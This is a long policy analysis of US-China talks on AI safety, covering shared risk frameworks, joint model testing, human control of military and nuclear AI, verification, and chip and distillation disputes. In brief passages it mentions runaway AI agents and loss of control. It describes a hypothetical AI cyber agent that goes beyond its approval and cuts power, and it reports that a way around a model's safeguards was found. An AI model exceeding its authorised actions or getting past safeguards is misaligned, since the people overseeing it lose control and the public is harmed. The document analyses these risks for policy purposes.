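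A comparison of US and Chinese documents found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about whether algorithms are transparent and systems are reliable. Both countries' documents also favoured involving many kinds of people in governing AI, and described AI as a way to improve safety.

This shows that the two countries use the same terms, but their officials may have less to discuss than it suggests. A Chinese regulator may want transparency so that the state can inspect an algorithm, while an American regulator may want it so that customers can understand a decision. Reliability looks like a more promising topic. MacCarthy and Schonander also want the talks to cover faulty code and bad recommendations that could damage critical infrastructure. Engineers in both countries would like to prevent such failures, and can discuss many of them without discussing weapons.

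The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is a better guide to current Chinese thinking on extreme risks. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2025 with the country's computer emergency centre, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. The framework also introduces a system for grading risks, but as guidance it does not by itself require developers to run any particular test.

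| Risk | China's Framework 2.0 | American testing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological and chemical misuse | Included | Energy Department on nuclear risks; CAISI on biology and chemistry |
| Hacking | Included | Main subject of the June order |
| Loss of control | Included | Not the focus of the June order; Bessent has raised uncontrollable agents |
| False or harmful content | Included, and central to the Cyberspace Administration's work | Not the focus of the June order |

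On paper, the overlap is largest in weapons and hacking, but hacking is the worst place to start because the American benchmark is secret and each side suspects the other's specialists of working for intelligence agencies. Biological and chemical misuse is therefore the strongest practical overlap, followed by loss of control, which the Chinese framework covers more directly than the June order does.

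The two sides might disagree about what models should say. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek measured, among other things, how often they repeated narratives favoured by the Communist Party. A Chinese regulator may penalise a model for failing to repeat them. If the agenda said only "model testing", the delegations could spend a morning on this disagreement and not get to biological risks.

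Beijing hasn't publicly accepted testing as a subject. EconoTimes noted in its report on Bessent's plan that Beijing didn't mention pre-release checks in its summary of the September agreement. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, though he warned that distrust could hinder even those.

CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could each test the same open-weight model on harmless tasks, such as repairing faulty software, and then compare their methods and scores without revealing any secrets. An international network of AI safety institutes, which doesn't include China, tried something similar on an American open-weight model in 2024 and found that small differences in method could change the results. If the two sides got different scores, their engineers would have to work out why, and would learn how the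 other side tests. American officials, including CAISI's, have had little serious contact with China's safety researchers, so Bessent and He would probably have to authorise the exchange.

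## What would human control of military AI require?

Human control of military AI would require a person with enough time and evidence to reject a machine's advice, and some way to stop an attack that has already begun. In his account of the Shenzhen meeting, Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans "involved" in military decisions, which is a weaker commitment. Neither government has put the agreement in writing, and whether Beijing accepts his version is unconfirmed. Neither side could easily check that the other was keeping such a promise, but a written one might still affect what armies build and what their officers feel able to refuse.

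### What Bessent and Xi said

Bessent described the agreement on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. His remarks, as quoted by The Straits Times, contain three different rules. The table compares them with Xi's remarks, as reported by Xinhua and relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

| Speaker | Words | What they cover |
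|---|---|---|
| Bessent | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision by AI |
| Bessent, same sentence | AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions, from start to finish |
| Bessent, on competition with China | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of a major operation |
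| Xi | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | AI in general |

Taken literally, the broadest of Bessent's rules would cover a program that decides which lorry to load first. The narrowest would let a general order an offensive and leave every later choice to machines. Bessent may not have noticed this difference while answering questions on television, but an officer who had to follow the rule would notice it.

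The presidents probably didn't discuss such details. They met for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and Trump's opening remarks alone touched on Iran, oil shipments and American farmers.

Xi's sentence doesn't mention armed forces. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he had said much the same at the White House in September, so the phrase doesn't show that he accepted a new military rule in Shenzhen. VOA found that the Shenzhen understanding, unlike the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, did not appear in any written statement.

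Beijing has had chances to confirm it. At a press conference on 26 November, a reporter brought up the Shenzhen meeting and asked whether China would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary. The spokesman, Chen Xi, answered that China was ready to carry out the presidents' "important consensus" and did not mention AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's transcript, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). The reporter hadn't asked about AI, so the omission is weak evidence of reluctance.

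Beijing has little reason to object to the general idea. In March the same ministry said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). Chinese officials may regard Bessent's remarks as a loose summary of that position, or they may not want an American treasury secretary to define it for them.

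### Which actions are "major"?

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how much human participation would be enough. It would be better to define major operations by their risk of escalation than by their size, because a hundred drones attacking an empty supply depot may matter less than one missile fired at a radar that warns of nuclear attack. However, somebody would have to judge the risk of escalation before the machine acted.

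Missile defence is the hardest case for a broad rule. A missile flying just above the waves may come over a ship's horizon about 30 kilometres away and, at one kilometre a second, hit the ship half a minute later. American and Chinese warships therefore carry guns that can detect, track and fire at a missile automatically once the crew has switched them on. If human involvement in "any" military decision meant approving each shot, both navies would have to switch these guns to a slower mode or break the rule, which presumably neither president intended.

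One could say that the crew decided when it turned the gun on. That's reasonable for a gun that fires only at fast objects coming towards the ship, because the crew can foresee what it will hit. The argument is much weaker for a drone swarm. A commander might send 200 drones towards a stretch of coast and let them divide the targets among themselves. He has approved the launch, which satisfies Bessent's narrowest rule, but he may not know which buildings they will hit.

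Armies want this autonomy partly because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link. A rule that required a person to approve each strike would also have to require a drone to turn back or land when it lost contact. Commanders would lose some drones and abandon some attacks as a result, especially against an enemy who was good at jamming.

Cyber operations may fall outside the understanding. Intelligence agencies conduct many of them, and either government could argue that an agency's intrusion isn't a military action. It is also hard to say when a cyber operation starts. An officer might approve an AI agent's entry into a power company's network in March without intending any damage, and in June the agent might find a way to cut the electricity. If the March approval still counts, a human was "involved" in the blackout even though nobody ordered it.

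### One target list, three standards of control

A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether human control would require a commander to confirm each attack or whether approving a whole operation would be enough. Even confirming each attack can mean very different things.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

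In a hypothetical case based on those disputed figures, a commander receives an AI-generated list of 120 targets, 12 of which are mistakes. The commander could exercise control in three ways.

| Standard | What the commander must do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Approve or reject each name | 40 minutes, at 20 seconds each |
| Informed review | Examine the evidence and the danger to civilians, with real freedom to reject | 20 hours of work, at 10 minutes each |
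| Control until impact | Do the informed review, confirm the target again just before the strike and be able to call it off | 20 hours, plus somebody watching each strike |

All three would satisfy Bessent's wording, since each involves a human. Under sign-off, the commander might catch an obviously absurd name, such as a colleague's, and there would be someone to hold responsible afterwards. But he would also be blamed for the other mistakes, which he would have almost no chance of finding.

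An informed review should catch more errors if the commander sees the original pictures and messages as well as the machine's score. Five officers could finish the list in four hours, which is fast enough for buildings but may be too slow for people in cars. Control until impact also guards against changes after the review, such as a school bus stopping beside the target. It requires a working link to the weapon, so jamming would defeat this standard first.

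People with more time to decide are less likely to wrongly overrule or wrongly trust a machine, but they can still do either. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed the aircraft was diving towards them, although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing. In 2003 the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait made the opposite mistake. Their computer classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted this and shot it down, killing the two airmen aboard.

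Informed human review seems a fair minimum for attacks that an army plans hours ahead, but a ship's crew under missile attack could not meet that standard. A usable agreement would therefore have to set different standards for different situations, which is much more work than promising human involvement everywhere.

An army can test whether its officers properly review targets by adding ten false ones to a target list used in training and counting how many the officers reject. If they approve nine, the review is only a formality. Armies could run this test without telling a foreign government anything.

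### What American and Chinese policy allow

The main American rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving each target.

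Senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Human-supervised systems that protect ships and bases from sudden attack don't need the review, and the directive excludes cyber capabilities. The Pentagon had already made exceptions for two of the cases that Bessent's remarks leave unclear.

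The Pentagon's priorities have changed since 2023, though it is unconfirmed whether it has revised the directive. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, for the Epoch Times, that Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, five days after the White House published its agreement with China on an AI dialogue. A single command could improve testing and training. But commanders whose job is to expand the use of autonomous weapons will probably find the review process slow, and the defence secretary can change a directive without asking Congress.

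Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills in June that would strengthen human responsibility for military AI. One deals with accountability and judgement, and the other with protecting human skills as AI spreads through the armed forces. The skills matter because an officer who has never chosen a target without a machine may be unable to tell when the machine is wrong. Frudd reported in November that Congress had passed neither bill.

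China has supported a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on conventional weapons, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" system. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human control for its whole mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of the circumstances, and learns in ways that take it beyond what people expected.

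If a ban applied only to weapons with all five features, it would cover almost nothing an army would want. A drone that hunts for its own targets would be acceptable as long as somebody could switch it off. Even a general who didn't care about civilians would want an off switch to protect his own troops.

Chinese spokesmen use stronger language. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* reports that the ministry has called for "absolute human control" over the weapon systems concerned. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports that the ministry's spokesman objected in March to letting AI "excessively" affect war decisions and to giving algorithms power over life and death. He was criticising the American military, and the word "excessively" would still allow considerable use of AI in China's own decisions.

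China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), hopes to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. In a war, the US and Chinese militaries would be competing on that speed, although Bessent maintains that keeping humans involved has "nothing to do with competition". If an informed review takes four hours and sign-off without one takes 40 minutes, officers on the side that reviews properly will know that they are losing more than three hours.

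The US and China also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. They could still reach an agreement with each other. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit, so he might be more willing to make an agreement with Xi than to join one with dozens of governments.

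### AI in nuclear warning

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, people and computers a country would use to detect a nuclear attack and order its own. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Officers judge whether the signals are real and tell the leader, who decides what to do. The system then carries any order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

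The Lima statement covers only the leader's decision. Before that decision, AI could combine the signals, estimate how likely an attack is and recommend a response. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and an American president might have less than ten minutes of that to decide. If his screen shows a 95% chance of attack, he is still formally in control but has no time to find out where the number came from.

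The best-known false alarm shows why the earlier stages matter. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Petrov would not have made the decision to launch. If the Soviet Union had automated his job and left the launch decision to its leader, it would have complied with the Lima statement, but the leadership might have received a warning of attack instead of a report of a malfunction.

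AI could also cause trouble without being connected to the warning system. China relies partly on mobile, truck-mounted missiles because they are hard to find. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI could locate these missiles in satellite images, they might think they had to fire them early in a crisis or lose them. Humans would still make every decision, and the danger would come from the analysis they relied on.

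In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. That pledge was broader than the Lima statement. The word "informing" seems to include warning of an attack, and China has not publicly accepted it.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the two countries should deepen and widen their nuclear understanding, according to AI Safety in China. He would widen it by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and taking the subject to the United Nations. Britain and France made much the same promise as the United States in 2022, so adding Russia would matter most, but Russia has resisted such wording. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had an opportunity to address the subject in November, when they met in Shenzhen and issued a peace declaration. China's foreign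 minister did not mention AI when he summarised the declaration that evening, according to United Daily News.

Sun's idea of deepening seems more valuable. He wants detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks, with red lines that both sides accept. He is probably right that a total ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic. Warning systems have depended on computers for decades, and no clear boundary separates AI from the rest of their software. A ban might also lead to more false alarms by ruling out better analysis.

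Sun's summary doesn't specify the red lines. One might bar anyone from reporting an attack to a leader on the basis of a single AI assessment, and require trained people to first compare data from at least two kinds of sensor. Another might forbid software from raising the readiness of nuclear forces on its own. Both would keep a person between warning and response, where Petrov worked.

### Why compliance is hard to check

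Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't verify human control by looking at a weapon, because that control depends on software and procedures that can change without visibly altering it. A software update that takes a few minutes could allow a drone that previously needed human approval for each strike to attack without it.

Inspectors could not confirm human control just by reading the software. They would also need proof that the weapon runs the same program they read, and that nobody would replace it after they left. Reading the software would also teach them how to deceive or disable the weapon, which is enough reason for either army to refuse. Watching an exercise is easier to arrange, but officers who know that foreigners are present will review every target carefully, whether or not they normally do.

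Records could help a little. Each army could log who approved each strike and when, and give the other side a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that would expose any later alteration. The code doesn't reveal the log's contents, so they would stay secret unless the army agreed to share them after an incident. But the log might be false from the start, and even a true one shows only that an officer pressed a button, not whether he thought about the decision.

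The speed of an attack is the best clue outsiders have to whether people controlled it. If a swarm finds and destroys 200 moving vehicles within a few seconds of reaching a valley, no person can have reviewed each target. That would be good evidence against a claim of strict control, but it would come during a war, when proof of a broken promise is of little use. Outsiders also couldn't tell from the speed whether officers had rushed through a target list the day before.

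### What an unverifiable promise can do

Some promises influence a government even though nobody can check them. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. American planners do not rely on that pledge, and no inspection could confirm what a Chinese leader would do in a war. For decades, though, China kept a small arsenal and was widely believed to store most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which is how a country might behave if it meant the pledge. (Poverty and technical limits would explain some of this too.)

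The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, shows the risk of relying on such promises. The United States had already decided to destroy its weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. The treaty influenced governments that were willing to comply, but it also helped others conceal their programmes.

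A promise on military AI would fall somewhere between these cases, depending on how much a country could gain by cheating. A leader has little reason to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so a promise not to do so is fairly believable. But letting a drone swarm choose its own targets may win a battle, so each side should expect the other to break a rule against it, or at least to interpret the rule loosely.

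The promise could still do some good inside each military. If the Pentagon wrote a minimum review time into its requirements, contractors would have to build screens that show the evidence, and instructors would have to teach officers to use them. An officer told to approve 120 targets in 40 minutes could then point to the rule and refuse. His commander might overrule him, but would have to do so openly and perhaps explain it later.

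An American officer can't cite Bessent's television interview as authority. Xi's words carry great weight in the PLA, but the remarks Chinese media published concern AI in general and contain no standard for an officer to apply. Both governments could fix this by publishing instructions to their own forces. They wouldn't need to verify each other's instructions or use the same ones.

Liao told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said there was still a lack of scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

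In one possible scenario, American surveillance drones near the Chinese coast change course because of bad weather. A Chinese AI system classifies the turn as preparation for an attack and recommends that a regional commander shoot down the aircraft controlling the drones, with four minutes to act. American and Chinese officers could each work out who sees the recommendation, what evidence comes with it, who may refuse it, and whether shooting down one aircraft is a "major" action. They could compare most of their answers without revealing any software.

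The two militaries' working group on crisis communication would be a sensible place to try this, though Chen Xi did not mention AI in the remarks about its November meeting that Xinhua published.

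## Can talks on safety be kept apart from the contest over chips?

The United States and China can keep a channel for AI incidents apart from their dispute over chips, and in the autumn of 2026 they mostly did. Keeping the two apart gets harder as the talks become more ambitious, because an exchange on testing raises the question of access to models, and a limit on AI development would probably have to limit chips too. The two governments' agreements so far do not require either to slow its AI development.

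### Why many in Washington fear a trap

Aalok Mehta of CSIS said in May that American policymakers avoided formal talks with China because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes the theory behind this view, which is that the first company to build AGI would have a system that could train better versions of itself, and would leave every competitor behind. Anyone who believes this will see even a few months' delay as a disaster, and will wonder why a country that is behind wants to discuss restraint.

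Daniel Remler, who was in Geneva for the State Department, wants the administration to approach such talks with "clear-eyed expectations anchored to our own national interests". The same article describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and then secures easier terms. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cyber negotiations under Obama. China bargained for some of the allowances given to developing countries, so the trade example is fair. The cyber example is weak, because the 2015 agreement required nothing of American companies and Chinese intrusions stayed low for a while afterwards.

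Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. Opinion in Congress did not split along party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Blumenthal's worry is reasonable for an exchange of testing methods, but a message about a runaway agent need not reveal much valuable intellectual property.

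These critics suspect that China wants either to slow the United States, the leader in AI, or to win concessions. The evidence for the second motive is stronger, because the Chinese delegation in Geneva turned to export controls. If Beijing mainly wanted to slow American laboratories, it would likely have welcomed the American warnings in Geneva about runaway AI and pressed for limits in September. It reportedly brushed the warnings aside, and the September texts contain no limits.

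### Why many in Beijing fear containment

Many in Beijing suspect that Washington uses safety as a cover for holding China back. That suspicion led the party journal to complain of an "ecosystem blockade" and Cai Cuihong to make it a condition that China not simply join frameworks Washington had written alone.

Chinese readers can point to Americans who argue for both safety and restrictions. On 14 May, while Trump and Xi were meeting, Anthropic published a report on the future of AI leadership. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the report warned that Chinese laboratories could get within a few months of American models by using loopholes in the chip rules, renting computers abroad and copying model answers. Anthropic wanted China kept further behind, although its Mythos model had done more than anything else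 to bring about the safety talks.

Scott Bessent has a similar double role. He leads the AI talks for the United States. In November the Commerce Department announced new chip limits, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes as "written by and at the direction of" Bessent's department and the National Security Council.

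But a government can sincerely fear an accident and also want to win. If the United States used the safety talks to demand that China build weaker models or stop publishing them, that would be evidence that safety was a pretext. Neither September text contains such a demand. The Fudan writers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Chip sales are a good way to tell whether Washington wants Chinese AI companies to prosper, which it plainly does not, but they reveal little about whether it would tell the truth about an AI agent loose in a Chinese port.

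### The disputes over chips

**Licensed H200 sales.** The H200 is an Nvidia chip one generation behind the Blackwell chips that Washington bars from China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider H200 exports case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including a cap at half the number shipped to American customers, third-party testing in the United States and a 25% tariff as the chips pass through the country. According to the Fudan writers, the conditions heightened Chinese fears that somebody might tamper with the chips.

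Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, but few of the chips arrived. Bessent attributed this to a "paucity of orders" from companies trying to build up Chinese alternatives, but the weak orders seem to reflect a decision by the Chinese government more than a lack of interest among buyers. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, even though Chinese companies needed increasing computing power.

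Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. In early December Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

**Overseas data centres.** A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips can rent time on them in another country, such as Malaysia. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a company with its headquarters or parent in China more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points on the American scale of processing performance. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760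 of them, far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre later takes on a Chinese customer above the limit. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too, because American officials fear that dealers will send the chips on to China.

The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies can comment until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to tell companies that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and that it had backed a bill to extend its authority. For now the rule is having an effect, and Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said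 it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

The MATCH Act is a bill that would press American allies to stop selling China most of the machines that print circuits onto silicon with deep ultraviolet light, and give them eight months to comply. Chinese manufacturers use these machines to make AI chips, though slowly and wastefully. They also use them to make ordinary chips, and China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* argues that the ban would raise prices far beyond AI and speed up China's own toolmaking. Local toolmakers' share of Chinese purchases has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter.

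Congress is considering the MATCH Act with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three will probably become law, but as of 4 December they had not. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act slightly, so that foreign companies could still service restricted machines in China if they got American permission.

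The bills had sponsors from both parties but had been stuck for more than a year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the best-known opponent of chip controls.

The affair seems to have had more effect on Congress than on the talks. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss it in Shenzhen.

### The disputes over models

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and produced 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. The student gains chosen skills cheaply, but it doesn't learn everything the teacher can do, and its developers still need chips. A Reuters investigation of more than 300 documents, carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, found that the practice had spread from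 Chinese universities to industry with official encouragement. Distillation is also common outside China and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competing models.

In July the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying American work in its Kimi K3 model. Researchers replied that there was no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Beijing in turn accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*). In September several US agencies issued a joint warning about Chinese distillation. China's commerce ministry called the technique neutral and promised countermeasures if Washington used it to justify punishing Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses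 US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). At the end of that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting against real theft, but they made no concrete promises, an American official told Reuters.

Distillation is the hardest of these disputes to keep out of safety talks because it is partly a safety problem. A model trained on another model's answers about hacking may learn to hack without learning when to refuse. Engineers could study how to make safeguards carry over to the copy without first settling which company copied from which, but an American company that believes Moonshot stole from it may not want to help.

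**Access to Anthropic's models.** The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was broader than a restriction on China. It required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. The order is no longer in force for either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that exports of Mythos and Fable no longer needed a licence, as The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported on 30 June. (Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander wrote two weeks later that Mythos 5 was still restricted to approved American users, which does not fit the letter.)

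Lifting the order did not give China access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Anthropic had already refused Chinese access, and that Paul Triolo calls the idea of allowing it "politically radioactive" in the United States.

In October the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. It also sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). As far as is publicly known, both measures are still in force.

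### Separate talks or a bargain?

MacCarthy, Schonander and McGuire all want chips kept out of the safety talks. If the two issues are separate, a senator can vote for the MATCH Act and still support a hotline, and a failed trade negotiation need not stop either country from explaining a runaway AI agent to the other.

China gets less out of the talks if they exclude chips. Before the May summit, Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group, a research firm, called it a "really crucial window" for Beijing to get the MATCH Act stopped, Chen reported. If the Americans refuse to discuss what matters most to Beijing, China may send junior officials or treat the meetings as a courtesy. China has its own reasons to fear AI accidents and criminals, but these may not be enough to persuade it to accept burdensome terms.

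Under linkage, Washington could offer to license some chips if China required its developers to test for biological misuse before publishing a model. That would give China a reason to impose a requirement it might otherwise put off. But the bargaining power that makes linkage attractive is shrinking. Beijing is already turning away H200s, so the offer would have to include Blackwells or chipmaking machines. Trump supports keeping Blackwells from China, and if the AI Overwatch Act passes, Bessent will be unable to offer them for at least 18 months.

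Under such a bargain, delivered chips would also stay in China for years, while a testing rule could lapse the following month. Washington could protect itself by spreading out deliveries, but the two governments could then dispute each shipment.

The greatest danger of linking safety talks to chips is that either side can threaten to cut off the channel to put pressure on the other. China suspended the cyber working group after the 2014 indictments and cancelled military meetings over Taiwan in 2022. If a deal on an incident line had included chip licences, Beijing would have had an excuse to stop answering the line when the November rule came out.

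### What the record supports

| When | Chips and models | AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Washington refuses to negotiate over chip controls | Officials meet in Geneva, without a second meeting |
| November 2024 | The controls remain, and Xi complains about them | Biden and Xi agree on the Lima sentence |
| May 2026 | Reports emerge that Washington has approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies | Trump and Xi agree to start a dialogue |
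| September 2026 | US agencies accuse Chinese companies of distillation | Officials hold the first dialogue and agree on a channel |
| October 2026 | Washington bans Chinese AI from civilian agencies and sanctions five companies | Beijing asks Washington to make good use of the dialogue |
| November 2026 | The data-centre rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet on the same day |

The Americans ruled out any bargain over export controls before the Geneva meeting. They were trying to keep safety separate from chips, but the Chinese did not accept this, and export controls pushed safety aside. Because no bargain was tried, Geneva does not show how linking the two would have gone. Chips were also only one of several reasons why no second meeting followed. The Lima sentence, which came while the controls were still in place, is better evidence that China will set the dispute aside when a commitment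 requires it to give up little.

The May 2026 summit is harder to interpret. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) presents the summit as having kept AI security talks separate from the chip dispute, and attributes this partly to China's growing self-reliance. However, Trump first told reporters that chip controls "didn't come up" and then said that they did. The approvals may also have improved the mood without anyone calling them a concession.

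Since September, AI has been handled under the trade consultations, so the same people negotiate both subjects. The terms are separate, since neither government has published an exchange of chips for safety, but this arrangement may tempt them to make one. Nobody yet knows whether the AI dialogue would survive a breakdown in the trade talks, because Bessent and He Lifeng have kept talking throughout. The trade truce expires in January, which could be the first serious test.

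The best evidence that the safety talks can be kept apart from the chip contest is China's response to the autumn restrictions. On 20 October China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke the ban on Chinese AI, and in the same statement said it hoped the United States would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November the foreign ministry called the data-centre rule "typical economic coercion", as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" but asked for consultation. Xi then received Trump in Shenzhen as planned.

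This shows fairly clearly that a new American restriction need not end contact on AI. It is weaker evidence about the working talks, because Xi was hosting a regional summit that week and had strong reasons not to spoil it, and because it is unconfirmed whether officials held the AI dialogue planned for late November. Beijing may also be waiting to see whether the rule survives the comment period. If China retaliated in January by suspending the dialogue, that would suggest it had only delayed its response in the autumn, rather than kept the talks separate from the dispute over chips.

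On this evidence the incident line should have its own duty staff, who could keep exchanging messages if Bessent and He stopped meeting. Chips could stay in the trade talks, where both governments expect to bargain. Testing would be harder to place, because it would bring the dispute over access to models into either set of talks.

### Do talks require anyone to slow down?

Sending a warning about an AI incident does not delay anyone's next model. Exchanging testing methods takes some engineers' time. Testing before release can delay a model by weeks, but each country already asks for this in its own way and could stop without the other's consent. Only an agreement to limit training or releases would slow AI development itself.

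Both governments have declined to go that far. Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Beijing has been less blunt. Its commerce ministry speaks of "placing equal emphasis on development and security", which leaves room for restraint in principle, but Xi's government accepted a September text that contained no limits.

Kyle Chan of Brookings and Bessent both think the American lead makes it easier for Trump's administration to talk. If they are right, chip controls make Washington more willing to talk by protecting that lead, but they also give Beijing another reason to think the talks are a cover.

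The lead may be too small to justify so much confidence. In March the best American model scored only 2.7% above the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, according to Stanford figures that the Fudan writers cite. Users' preferences are a poor guide to hacking ability, where the gap may be wider. McGuire, who thinks cooperation is difficult because China is close behind, would expect talks to get harder as the gap narrows. That is a reason to finish the incident channel soon, although a government losing its lead might also become more interested in limits.

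Some leaders of American AI laboratories have argued for slowing down together. In an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match that commitment. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

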